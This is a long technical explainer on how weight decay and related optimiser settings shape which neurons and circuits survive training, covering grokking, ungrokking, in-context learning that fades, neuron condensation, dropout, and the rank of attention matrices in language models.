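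The next experiment equalised credit by rescaling each neuron's gradient to the layer's average size at every step, without changing its direction, before passing it to Adam. The effective number rose to about 254, and no neuron was nearly unused. Training loss stayed within a few per cent of its earlier value, but test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The effects of removing single neurons also became more even, so larger outgoing weights don't fully explain the change.

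Equalising credit changes both the gradient and its size relative to the decay. A further experiment separated the two by multiplying each neuron's gradient, its decay or both by a factor of its own:

| What the researchers rescaled | Effective neurons | Nearly unused | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 155 | 84 | 99.5% |
| Gradient, to equalise credit | 254 | 0 | 97.6% |
| Decay only, by the inverse factor | 254 | 0 | 97.9% |
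| Gradient and decay together | 147 | 92 | 99.6% |

Rescaling only the decay had the same effect on neuron use as equalising credit. Equalising credit had almost no effect when each neuron's ratio of credit to decay was kept unchanged. The ratio therefore determines which neurons stay in use.

A neuron can receive low credit even if it is suited to the task. When the researchers gave neurons random, unequal amounts of credit and kept those amounts fixed, the network became about as concentrated as the credit. When they instead reshuffled the standard network's unequal credit among the neurons at every step, about 254 effective neurons remained, so a neuron drops out only if its credit stays low for a long time.

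Seven other optimisers, including Muon and RMSProp, also produced concentrated networks with coupled decay. The exception was Nero, which normalises each neuron's gradient separately and ran without decay. It kept about 252 effective neurons. Normalising each neuron's update doesn't prevent concentration if the decay goes through the same normalisation. Adam-mini normalises both together, and it produced a network as concentrated as Adam's.

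Sager and colleagues generalise the result. A neuron stays in use when its credit is large relative to the part of its update that doesn't scale with the gradient. They identify three such parts: coupled decay, Adam's ε, and decay of the neuron's gain (a trainable multiplier on its output). Earlier studies had treated these as separate causes of unused neurons.

Adam's constant ε matters when gradients become so small that √v falls below it. Adam then no longer compensates for a small gradient, so neurons with the least credit take the smallest steps while AdamW's weight decay continues at the usual rate. This happened in a small transformer with 4,096 feed-forward neurons, where √v fell to about 10⁻¹¹ and the effective number of neurons was 61% of the total. Equalising credit raised it to 99%. Equalising credit while holding its ratio to ε fixed still gave 82%, so the ratio explains only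 about half of the effect.

### The same test in a language model

The language model had about 30 million parameters and six blocks, each with 1,536 feed-forward neurons. Sager and colleagues trained it on 393 million tokens of simple stories. In the balanced version, they made each neuron's decay proportional to its gradient and left the average decay unchanged.

| Training method | Nearly unused neurons | Validation loss |
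|---|---|---|
| Adam with L2 | 23.9% | 1.378 |
| Adam with L2, decay balanced | 1.3% | 1.367 |
| Adam with L2, credit equalised but ratio held fixed | 30.7% | 1.388 |
| AdamW | 0.9% | 1.330 |

Most of the unused neurons were in the first two blocks, where about half the neurons were unused. Balancing the decay lowered the loss in each of five runs, by 0.007 to 0.014. Since AdamW did better still, the result mainly tests the explanation. It doesn't imply that models trained with AdamW lose a quarter of their neurons.

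### Neurons that stop learning under Muon

Decoupled decay doesn't guarantee that every neuron survives. Muon, which some developers now use for large models, averages a weight matrix's gradients over training steps and then sets all the singular values of the result to 1. This makes the step equally large in every singular direction, but each neuron corresponds to a row of the matrix, and some rows can still receive much smaller steps than others.

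*Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a weight matrix has more rows than columns, a row with very small recent gradients also gets a small step, unless the matrix of averaged gradients is nearly rank-deficient. That row's neuron then learns slowly and contributes little to the output, so its gradients stay small.

Dewulf and colleagues looked for dead neurons in two published models trained with Muon. They counted a neuron as dead if its share of the update was below 1% of the average and its activation was below 5% of the layer's median. In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of 524,288 feed-forward neurons (1.1%) met both conditions, mostly in the early layers. In the first layer of Laguna-XS.2, about 2,340 of 8,192 did (29%). Over 99% of these neurons were dead on web text, code and mathematics alike, so they weren't specialised for one kind of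 text. They treat these counts as preliminary because they had only the finished models and couldn't follow the neurons through training.

Their own optimiser, Aurora, gives every row an equally large step, and no neurons died in their experiments with it. A model with 1.1 billion parameters averaged 57.2% on eight benchmarks with Aurora and 56.0% with Muon. Nearly all of that gain came from MMLU, and Aurora did worse on two other benchmarks. Aurora's advantage in training loss grew as the researchers widened the feed-forward layers, which fits the idea that Muon wastes some of the neurons in those layers.

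### Lost capacity or spare capacity?

An unused neuron contributes almost nothing to the finished network, so removing it does no harm. Capacity is lost only if the neuron could have done something useful. There is some evidence that it could, because the language model's loss fell when balanced decay kept more neurons in use. But the loss fell by less than 1%, even though balancing kept more than a fifth of the feed-forward neurons from falling out of use. Balancing also changed the decay on every other neuron, which may account for part of the improvement.

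In modular addition, the extra neurons didn't improve accuracy, and many of the neurons that survive under AdamW aren't necessary. An AdamW network had about 238 effective neurons but could be pruned to 77 before test accuracy fell below 95%. A network trained using Adam with L2 could be pruned to 70.

Using more neurons makes a network more robust to damage. When the researchers deleted the most important neurons one at a time, accuracy fell below 50% after 23 deletions in the standard network and 61 in the equalised one. However, the standard network is easier to compress. When the researchers deleted the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first, they could remove 62% of the standard network's layer and 20% of the equalised network's while keeping test accuracy above 90%.

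The concentrated network was also faster at learning a related task. Sager and colleagues took networks that could add and retrained them to subtract. They counted the epochs, or passes through the training data, needed to reach 90% test accuracy:

| Starting network | Epochs to learn subtraction |
|---|---|
| Concentrated (standard training) | 640 |
| Equalised | 1,540 |
| New network | 1,410 |

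Much of the advantage came from the nearly unused neurons. In a separate set of runs, the concentrated network took 652 epochs and the equalised one 1,480. Removing the nearly unused neurons from the concentrated network raised its total to 1,204, which closed two thirds of the gap. These neurons still had small weights that could grow again, so the network could use them for the new task without disturbing its addition circuit.

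The benefit appeared only on tasks that needed new combinations of features the network already had. When only the final step of the calculation changed, concentrated networks learned no faster than equalised ones. On multiplication, which needs different features, both learned more slowly than a network trained from scratch. Unused neurons can therefore help with later training, but the clearest evidence comes from one small arithmetic task.

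### Layers whose scale doesn't matter

Decay doesn't weaken a layer's function if a normalisation step rescales the layer's output as a whole, because multiplying all the layer's weights by a positive number c then changes nothing:

f(cw) = f(w)

Multiplying all the weights by a positive number c doesn't change the loss, so the loss gradient doesn't oppose the decay. But it divides the gradient by c. If decay halves the weights, the gradient doubles, and a step of plain gradient descent becomes four times as large relative to the weights. With Adam, the relative step doubles, because Adam's step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. This relative step size is called the effective learning rate. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) identifies an increase in it as one of the ways decay acts.

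The shrinking eventually stops, because the optimiser's steps keep adding length to the weights. Chou (2025), in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*, calculates the balance for decoupled decay. If C is the average squared size of the optimiser's update before multiplication by the learning rate, each step adds about η²C to the squared size of the weights, and decay removes about 2ηλ times that squared size. The two are equal when

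‖w‖² ≈ ηC / (2λ)

Quadrupling λ therefore halves the size of the weights. The formula assumes that updates are unrelated to the current weights, and it does not depend on how useful the layer is.

*Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) compares this balance in the two versions of Adam. The final size of the weights and their relative step depend on the size of the gradient with L2 but not with AdamW. The paper proposes that AdamW's more even steps may explain its advantage. Chou's evidence suggests otherwise. He modified AdamW so that the part of each update at right angles to the weights could no longer change their overall size. An image classifier trained this way reached 77.15% accuracy, against 77.45% with ordinary AdamW.

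Two experiments suggest that much of weight decay's benefit in some networks comes from controlling the scale of the weights. Bjorck and colleagues trained image classifiers without decay but rescaled the weights after each epoch to match the scale of those in a network trained with it, which roughly reproduced decay's effect. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) held the scale of each weight matrix fixed in a language model trained with a version of Muon. Without decay, this model slightly outperformed one trained with ordinary Muon and tuned decay.

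Scale invariance protects only the weights that a normalisation step rescales together. If a single neuron's weights shrink while the rest of the layer stays the same, that neuron's share of the output falls. Many layers in current language models lack this protection. Chou notes that most layers in the Llama 3 design don't feed directly into a normalisation step.

### When decay switches off a gain

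Most normalisation steps end by multiplying each neuron's signal by a gain. Weight decay on the gain weakens the function, because no normalisation follows to restore the signal. The gain and the neuron's outgoing weights also multiply each other, as the factors did in the two-matrix network, so an L2 penalty on both can reduce a weak neuron's contribution to zero.

Layer normalisation rescales all the neurons in a layer together. When Sager and colleagues added it to their arithmetic networks, the number of nearly unused neurons rose from 81 to 164 out of 256, with test accuracy at 100%. The increase came from layer normalisation's trainable gain. When the researchers changed only the first hidden layer, adding a trainable gain and bias without normalisation left 231 neurons nearly unused, as many as full layer normalisation did. Layer normalisation without a gain had little effect.

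Equalising the gradients of the incoming weights didn't help in these networks, because the gain and the outgoing weights have their own ratios of gradient to decay. Adjusting the decay on both brought every neuron back into use. Most current training code avoids the problem by applying decay only to weight matrices. Doing so also raised the effective number of neurons from 61% to 82% of the total in the small transformer affected by ε.

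### Cautious weight decay

Decay can also spare useful weights by acting only when it doesn't oppose the optimiser. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious Weight Decay*, propose a rule for each weight w and the update u that the optimiser is about to subtract:

- If u and w have the same sign, or u is zero, apply decay as usual.
- If they have opposite signs, skip the decay.

When the signs match, the optimiser is already moving the weight towards zero, so decay only speeds this up. When they differ, the optimiser is moving the weight away from zero, and ordinary decay would work against it. *IMU-1* (2026), a training recipe for small language models, uses the rule for this reason.

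Ordinary decay changes the solution that training reaches. In Krogh and Hertz's formula, for example, it halved the weight along the direction with A = 0.1. Chen and colleagues' analysis suggests that AdamW changes the solution differently, by minimising the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ.

With the cautious rule, the direction with A = 0.1 would keep its full weight, apart from tiny fluctuations, because decay would stop once the weight fell below its ideal value and the gradient pointed away from zero. A direction with A = 0 would still decay to zero. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, under this rule, continuous-time versions of several optimisers, including Adam, settle where the slope of the original loss is zero. If many such solutions are connected, the weights continue to shrink along them until no weight can get smaller without another getting larger.

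They also trained a language model with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens:

| Decay used with AdamW | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.70 |
| Ordinary | 2.65 |
| Cautious | 2.56 |
| Skipped at random, as often as under the cautious rule | 2.82 |
| Skipped according to the sign of the current gradient | 2.75 |

The random version did worst, so the benefit came from which weights the rule spared, not just from using less decay. The poor result with the current gradient is harder to explain if the aim is to protect weights that the loss is pushing outwards. One likely reason is noise, since that gradient comes from a single batch, while AdamW's update averages over many. Chen and colleagues measured loss and accuracy but didn't count unused neurons, so it is unclear whether the cautious rule keeps more neurons in use or just lets the same ones have larger weights.

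## What happens when two components can do the same job?

When two components can do the same job, weight decay favours the one that requires smaller weights. The other can shrink or disappear even if it works perfectly, because the network can keep the loss low without it. The depth thresholds don't account for this because they assume that only one component can use each signal.

In the best-studied cases, a network can either memorise the training examples or learn a general method. Both give correct answers on those examples, but only the general method works on new inputs. Weight decay usually helps the general method replace memorisation, but with too little training data it can help memorisation replace the general method.

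### How a penalty divides strength between circuits

Varma and colleagues built a simple model of this competition, in which a network contains several circuits that give identical outputs on the training data. The network multiplies each circuit's output by an adjustable strength, w, and adds the results. The training loss depends only on the total strength, so a small increase in any circuit's strength has the same effect on the loss. The circuits differ in P, the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) that a circuit needs for a strength of 1. A circuit with a lower P is more efficient.

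Making a circuit stronger requires larger weights, and depth determines how much larger. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. The model therefore assumes that a circuit of strength w has a norm of w^(1/κ) · P. This κ is a depth exponent, unrelated to the input variance κ in the threshold formulas. With an L2 penalty of strength α, each circuit adds

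(α/2) · P² · w^(2/κ)

to the loss. A small increase in its strength raises that cost at a rate of

(α/κ) · P² · w^(2/κ − 1)

When κ is below 2, this rate starts at zero and rises with w. The first bit of strength in any circuit costs almost nothing, so every circuit keeps some. For a given total strength, the penalty is lowest when all the rates are equal, which gives

w ∝ P^(−2κ/(2−κ))

When κ is above 2, the rate falls as w grows, so extra strength adds least to the penalty in a circuit that is already strong. Varma and colleagues prove that when κ is 2 or more, the lowest-loss solution gives strength only to the most efficient circuit.

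For example, two circuits could have norms of 1 and 2. With κ = 1.2 the exponent is −3, so the efficient circuit ends up 2³ = 8 times as strong as the other. The table gives the penalty, in units of α/2, for three ways of dividing a total strength of 9:

| Division of strength | κ = 1.2 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in the efficient circuit, 1 in the other | 36.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| All 9 in the efficient circuit | 38.9 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
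| All 9 in the inefficient circuit | 155.8 | 36.0 | 17.3 |

Keeping a little strength in the inefficient circuit lowers the penalty by about 8% when κ = 1.2, but keeping any strength there raises the penalty when κ = 2 or 3.

The same formulas apply to exact duplicates, which have equal norms. The best solution divides the strength equally between the two copies when κ < 2 and gives it all to one copy when κ > 2. At κ = 2, every division is equally good.

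However, training may not reach the best solution. When κ is above 2, a new circuit that starts with almost no strength can't grow, no matter how efficient it is. The same is true in networks with three matrices.

It is also unclear which value of κ suits a real network. Taken literally, the model gives a κ of at least 2 for any network with two or more layers. But Varma and colleagues used 1.2 in their simulations, and some of their trained networks ended with a mixture of circuits, which fits a κ below 2 better. Circuits in real networks can also share weights, which the model does not allow.

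### Grokking: a general method replaces memorised answers

The model may explain why a grokking network takes so long to perform well on new data. The network learns a memorising circuit quickly and a generalising circuit more slowly. The generalising circuit is more efficient, so weight decay gradually shifts strength to it from the memorising circuit.

Varma and colleagues first reproduced this in a simulation with κ = 1.2 and norms of 2 for the memorising circuit and 1 for the generalising circuit. They gave the generalising circuit a much smaller starting weight so it would grow slowly. It became substantial only after about 2,500 steps, and then replaced the memorising circuit while the total size of the weights fell. When they raised the generalising circuit's norm to 4, it never grew. When they let both circuits grow equally fast, the network generalised from the start.

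They then trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs. In one run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the weights were at their largest. The loss on new pairs began to fall around step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. Between steps 200 and 1,500, both circuits' outputs for the correct answer grew even though the weights were shrinking. The researchers suggest that training may have been removing weights that neither circuit needed.

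*Clustering and Alignment* (Muşat, 2024) recounts that Nanda and colleagues divided grokking on modular addition into memorisation, circuit formation and a last stage called clean-up. In the run by Varma and colleagues, the memorising circuit added almost nothing to the correct answer after step 4,000, yet the loss on pairs outside the training set kept falling. They infer that weight decay was still removing the wrong answers this circuit gave for those pairs. The timing is approximate, because their method of separating the two circuits tends to overestimate the generalising one.

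Memorisation had been useful for lowering the training loss. It gave perfect training accuracy by itself, and removing it at step 200 would have badly harmed training performance. Weight decay removed it because another circuit could provide the same training accuracy with smaller weights.

The generalising circuit can reach the same output strength with smaller weights than the memorising circuit only if there is enough data. A memorising circuit must store something for nearly every new example, while a generalising circuit already covers them. Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on so much data that over 95% of their output came from the generalising circuit. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same output strength, while the weights needed by the generalising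 networks stayed the same.

### Ungrokking: a general method disappears

If memorising fewer examples needs smaller weights, there should be a dataset size below which memorising needs smaller weights than generalising. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network that had already grokked would lose its generalising circuit if they continued training it on a small enough subset of the data. They called this ungrokking.

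Networks that had been trained on all 12,769 pairs and had reached 100% accuracy were trained further on between 390 and 1,494 of the same pairs. Accuracy on the full task fell to about 70% with 800 to 1,000 pairs, and to almost zero with the smallest sets. Accuracy on the pairs still used for training stayed at 100%, so monitoring only that number would have missed the loss. Full-task accuracy also fell in many cases across nine other arithmetic and algebraic tasks, often to nearly zero.

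Memorisation replaced the generalising circuit because the network could memorise the smaller dataset with small enough weights. This differs from forgetting through disuse, because the generalising circuit still gave the right answer for every remaining example.

The strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on final accuracy. The model predicts this, because α multiplies the penalty on both circuits and so cancels out of their ratio. Weaker decay can slow the replacement, but under this model it doesn't change which circuit has the smaller penalty.

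A network's history affected how well it generalised. In 200 runs that started from random weights and trained on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs each, at least six networks learned to generalise partially. One reached 83% accuracy, and another reached about 70% with roughly 2,000 pairs. A network that already had the generalising circuit kept the same 70% accuracy with less than half as much data. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of a single critical dataset size is too simple, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

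### Does grokking need weight decay?

Decay strongly affects how soon grokking happens. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports how many steps networks trained with AdamW on two tasks at once, addition and multiplication, needed before they generalised. These are the averages for addition:

| Weight decay | Steps | Decay × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,300 | 13,300 |
| 0.5 | 16,300 | 8,100 |
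| 0.3 | 28,500 | 8,500 |
| 0.2 | 45,200 | 9,000 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 9,800 |
| 0 | Never | |

For weight decay between 0.1 and 0.5, the number of steps before grokking is roughly inversely proportional to the decay. We would expect this if grokking happened only after decay had shrunk the memorising circuit by a certain factor.

Too much weight decay prevents learning. In modular addition with Adam and coupled decay, Sager and colleagues found that every run with a decay of up to 0.003 grokked, while none of five runs without decay generalised in 15,000 epochs. At 0.01, the networks couldn't fit the training data. The best strength also varies widely with the optimiser. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that it was 0.001 for a simple network trained with gradient descent and 5.0 for a transformer trained with AdamW, and attributes the gap to AdamW's rescaling of gradients.

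But networks can grok without decay. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a network with about 12,000 parameters to add modulo 10. The network grokked in 20% of runs without decay, 27% with a decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and none with 1.0. Varma and colleagues call grokking without decay the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent itself is also biased towards efficient circuits, though less strongly than decay, and that the two effects add together.

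Some apparent counterexamples still limit the size of the weights, but without weight decay. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, produced grokking with zero decay by starting from weights eight times the usual size and holding their total norm constant. When the norm is fixed, one circuit can grow only if another shrinks. In the model by Varma and colleagues, minimising the loss under this limit divides strength between circuits in the same way as an L2 penalty. The experiment shows that grokking can happen without decay, but it isn't evidence against efficiency as the cause.

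*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues instead that weight decay mainly keeps a network's outputs from growing until they cause rounding errors. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the cross-entropy by scaling up its outputs, without learning anything new. The outputs can become so large that rounding errors stop learning altogether. An optimiser that removes the scaling part of each update avoids much of the delay in generalisation that remains with weight decay. The paper also cites a case of grokking without regularisation under squared error, where increasing the outputs stops lowering the loss once they reach their targets.

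This account explains why a network without weight decay can get stuck before it finds a general method. It does not obviously explain why a network would lose that method when its dataset shrinks, a loss the efficiency account predicted. The two accounts are compatible, since this one concerns whether learning continues and the efficiency account concerns which circuit ends up stronger.

Decay in one layer can also affect what another layer learns. Muşat trained small networks that represented each number as a point on a plane. As he increased the decay, the number of networks that arranged these points in a circle rose from 0 to 18 out of 100. Networks with circles generalised better than those with other arrangements. He argues that without decay, the later layers draw very narrow boundaries around the points' current positions, which keeps the points from moving to better positions.

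The effect of weight decay can depend on when it is applied. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) trained transformers for 20,000 steps and measured their accuracy on inputs unlike those in training. Accuracy was 15% without decay and 91% with decay throughout. Applying the same total amount of decay in only the first 5,000 steps, at four times the strength, left accuracy at 15%. Starting this 5,000-step period anywhere between steps 2,500 and 12,500 worked as well as decay throughout. This fits the idea that decay selects between solutions that have already begun to form.

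### In-context learning that appears and then fades

In-context learning is a network's ability to use examples in its input to handle a new task without changing its weights. This ability can disappear during training, and the evidence conflicts over whether weight decay prevents or causes the loss.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one unlabelled image. The eight always included some characters of the same class as the unlabelled one, so the network could copy their label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it instead. To test for in-context learning, they replaced the labels with random zeros and ones, which made memorised labels useless.

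Without regularisation, the networks first learned to use the context. With further training, in runs of up to 50 million steps, they gradually lost this ability and relied on memory, while the training loss continued to fall. The effect of a penalty depended on where the researchers applied it:

| Weights with a penalty | In-context learning |
|---|---|
| None | Appeared, then faded |
| All, at a strength of up to 0.0001 | Faded less, or not at all |
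| All, at a higher strength | Faded again |
| Attention layers only | Faded |
| Feed-forward (MLP) layers only | Faded less |
| Image encoder only | Faded less |

Earlier research had found that transformers store memorised facts mainly in their feed-forward layers. A penalty on those layers makes memorising harder, so the in-context circuit remains useful. Penalising attention doesn't protect the circuit, because it makes the circuit itself harder to maintain. In this case, moderate decay preserved a useful ability by limiting the memorisation that competed with it.

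Varma and colleagues suggest that in-context learning is another general method that weight decay favours when there is enough data. In-context learning faded more slowly in runs with more character classes, but this is weak evidence for their suggestion because those runs had no weight penalty. The more likely reason is that the network took longer to memorise more classes.

Under very strong penalties, however, in-context learning faded and memorisation never developed to replace it. This looks more like the penalty deleting components outright than like competition between them.

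Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, reached the opposite conclusion about decay. They studied a small transformer with one attention layer and simplified it so that attention only used the context and the feed-forward layers only memorised. The network adds the two scores. Once it has learned to use the context, the loss is approximately

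c · e^(−w) + (λ/2) · w²

where w is the strength of the attention layer's score and λ is an L2 penalty on it. The number c measures how much the feed-forward layers still have to memorise. It starts near 1 and falls towards zero. The loss gradient pushes w up by c · e^(−w), and the penalty pulls it down by λw. They balance when

w · e^w = c / λ

With λ = 0.001, memorisation has this effect:

| c | Strength w | Probability of the right answer on a new item |
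|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 1.75 | 85% |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 52% |

The last column assumes that the feed-forward layers give no information about a new item, so a guess would be right half the time. The attention circuit works as well as before, but memorisation has removed its marginal contribution, so the penalty shrinks the circuit almost to nothing. Without the penalty, w would keep growing slowly and the ability wouldn't fade.

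In both studies, penalising attention doesn't protect in-context learning, but the results without any penalty differ. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that a single penalty on a complex network affects different circuits in ways that are hard to separate, but this can't explain why in-context learning fades in runs with no penalty. A more promising explanation is that their simplified model gives each strategy its own weights, so memorisation can make the attention circuit unnecessary but can't overwrite it.

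Later work found such overwriting. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the fading in a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The training settings it lists include no weight decay. In-context learning was replaced by a hybrid strategy, which used memorised pairings of characters and labels but worked only if the correct label also appeared somewhere in the context.

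The in-context and hybrid strategies used the same attention heads in the second layer. The change happened in the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous position and attended to their own instead. Putting the second layer's final weights into earlier versions of the network hardly changed its behaviour, except during a short period at the start of training. Freezing the first layer partway through training stopped the network from changing strategy. So the second-layer half of the in-context circuit survived and took on a new function. The slow development of the hybrid strategy also helped to build these shared heads, which helps to explain why in-context learning appeared at all.

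Which strategy lasted depended on the training data. In the original task, the context contained a different drawing of the character the network had to label. When the researchers used the same drawing in both places, in-context learning persisted. This suggests that in-context learning had faded in the original task because comparing different drawings was slightly less reliable than remembering the label, so switching to the hybrid lowered the loss.

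Other work also links fading to accuracy. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) predicts that in-context learning will fade when it becomes less accurate than memory. Its experiments reproduced the fading with handwritten characters, but suggested that it might not happen at all in an artificial task. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reviews an account in which the network at first classifies rare classes more accurately from context, then more accurately from memory once it has seen enough examples of them.

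A network that has grokked can also lose its general method. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a network trained without weight decay learned to generalise, then lost the ability with further training. The same network kept its test accuracy when trained with a weight decay of 0.01. A useful component can therefore disappear without weight decay. An alternative can replace it by fitting the training data slightly better or by needing smaller weights, and only the second reason depends on weight decay.

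### Neurons that merge

Under weight decay, competing neurons that started with different functions can come to compute the same thing, instead of one replacing another. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, call this condensation and analyse it in networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

Each neuron in the network computes a · ReLU(vx + b), where x is the input. The ratio of v to b and their signs give the neuron a direction, which determines where its output starts to rise. Two neurons with the same direction produce proportional outputs, so one larger neuron could replace both.

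The main example is a network of 200 neurons trained on four points from a function that two ReLU neurons can represent exactly. The network started from large random weights and fitted the points within about 450 epochs, when its neurons still pointed in many directions. The neurons' strengths then shrank until about epoch 16,000. By epoch 80,000, the surviving neurons had gathered into two tight groups. The error on new points fell long after the network had fitted the training points, as in grokking.

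Decay can't turn a neuron directly, because it shrinks v and b by the same fraction. It acts through the small error it leaves on the training data. For a single training point with target y, this error is approximately

−λy / (K + λ)

where K measures how strongly the weights can change the prediction. If λ is 0.1 and K is 10, the error is about 1% of the target. As decay shrinks the weights, K falls too, and at K = 1 the error is 9%. The gradient from this error turns neurons towards the directions that would reduce it most. Once the neurons' strengths have settled and these directions move slowly enough, the angles between nearby neurons shrink exponentially. Without decay, the error would approach zero and there would be little left to turn the neurons.

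Neurons that output zero for every training example don't take part. Like Krogh and Hertz's irrelevant directions, they simply decay to zero.

Condensation simplifies the function a network computes without removing the duplicate neurons. In this network, decay brings each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to the same size, as it did with the factors of a matrix product. The L2 penalty on a neuron is then proportional to its strength, so ten parallel neurons incur the same penalty as one neuron ten times as strong. This is the κ = 2 case for exact duplicates, where every division of strength is equally good. Clauw and colleagues also found that decay can leave a lot of duplication. In their arithmetic networks with a decay of 0.1, the information shared between groups of neurons increased in the last phase of grokking, as test accuracy rose.

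Xu and colleagues saw a similar alignment in the attention weights of a transformer trained with a weight decay of 0.8. This transformer was also much more accurate than one trained without weight decay on combinations missing from the training data. However, their theory doesn't extend to transformers, and the comparison doesn't show that alignment caused the higher accuracy. In some of their further tests on simple networks, the neurons gathered in more directions than the target function needed.

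### Dropout and spare copies

Dropout is a form of regularisation that encourages duplication. At each training step, it switches off a random fraction of the neurons in a layer and scales up the outputs of the rest to compensate. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that detects vertical lines in images of digits, which other neurons may come to depend on to recognise a 1. If dropout sometimes switches that neuron off, the others must learn to detect vertical lines themselves, and the network no longer relies on any one neuron to do so.

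A short calculation shows the size of the reward. Suppose a network needs an output of 1 from some feature and divides the job equally among m neurons. The average output under dropout is still 1, but it varies from step to step. With squared error, this variation adds

p / ((1 − p) · m)

to the average loss. When p is 0.5, the extra loss is 1 with a single neuron and 0.25 with four. The L2 penalty in the condensation example doesn't depend on how many neurons share the work, whereas dropout makes each further copy worth having. Deleting one of four equal copies from the finished network would lower the output by only a quarter.

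Dropout can also make neurons less alike. In the model studied in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025), it reduced the correlations between hidden neurons, because each neuron trained part of the time without the others. But Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which dropout caused condensation, where neurons become close copies of each other, even in networks that started from large weights. Whether dropout produces close copies or more independent neurons may depend on the network and the task.

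Spare copies also take up room that other features could use. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on three small logical tasks and estimated how many distinct features each network represented. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the estimate fell steadily, by up to half, with the largest drop in the narrowest networks. The paper proposes that networks trained with dropout keep several copies of their most important features, which displace less essential ones. If so, dropout protects a function against the loss of any one neuron, but in a small network it can remove other useful functions entirely.

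## What does weight decay remove inside language models?

In language models, strong weight decay makes each attention head use fewer directions, mainly in the part that selects which text the head attends to. Up to a point, this does little harm and often accompanies better predictions. The harm becomes measurable when decay is strong and training is long, and extreme decay can make attention matrices collapse.

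### Where attention multiplies two matrices

An attention head contains two products of matrices. The query and key matrices convert the model's internal state at each position into short lists of numbers, and the match between two lists determines how much the head copies from one position to the other. In the basic design, that match depends only on the product of the two matrices. The value and output matrices determine what the head copies, and they also act as a product. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that, as a result, a penalty on the separate matrices becomes a penalty on the singular values of the two products.

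They measured the effect in transformers with 125 million parameters, trained using AdamW on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. Each head could use at most 64 directions. They used the pseudo-rank, which is the share of a product's singular values, counted from the largest down, needed to reach 95% of their sum. If all 64 singular values are equal, the pseudo-rank is 0.95. If 32 are 1 and the other 32 are 0.05, it is 0.5, even though all 64 directions still exist. A lower pseudo-rank shows that strength is concentrated in fewer directions, but the weaker directions may remain.

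Kobayashi and colleagues varied the weight decay on the attention layers and kept it fixed elsewhere. As the decay rose, the pseudo-rank of the query-key and value-output products fell, and even a strength of 0.1 lowered it noticeably compared with no decay. They also found that in the finished weights of LLaMA-2-7B, the query and key matrices, and likewise the value and output matrices, were close to the balance that decay produces in a pair of multiplied matrices. This suggests that decay also pushed this widely used model towards lower rank, though it doesn't show how many directions the model lost.

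To see whether the lower rank did any harm, they set the decay separately for the attention and feed-forward layers and measured perplexity on new text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. These are some of their results:

| Decay on feed-forward layers | No decay on attention | 0.1 on attention | 0.25 on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
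| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

Raising the weight decay on attention from 0 to 0.1 lowered the loss by 0.004 to 0.010 in all five feed-forward settings tested. Raising it further to 0.25 increased the loss by 0.003 to 0.010 in all five. Predictions therefore improved as rank first fell, then got slightly worse as it fell further.

Setting attention's weight decay separately gave only a small gain. The best combination, 0.25 on the feed-forward layers and 0.1 on attention, had a loss about 0.005 lower than 0.25 on both. That difference is only slightly larger than the random variation between runs, although its direction was the same in every setting. Feed-forward decay had a larger effect, and raising it from 0 to 0.25 with attention decay at 0.1 lowered the loss by 0.034.

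### Larger models keep most of their rank at the default decay

Han and colleagues repeated the rank measurements in larger models with the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 designs. They trained most of them on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. In an OLMo-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, a weight decay of 1.0 cut the pseudo-rank of the query-key product to about half, while the default of 0.1 left the product close to full rank.

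The value-output product was much less sensitive and stayed close to full rank even at a weight decay of 1.0. In the Llama-2 models, its rank hardly changed up to that strength but collapsed at higher values, where performance also dropped sharply. Under the two-matrix formula, this contrast may mean that value-output directions reduce the loss more per unit of weight. Attention could need fewer directions to choose where to read than to carry the information, but these measurements don't test that explanation.

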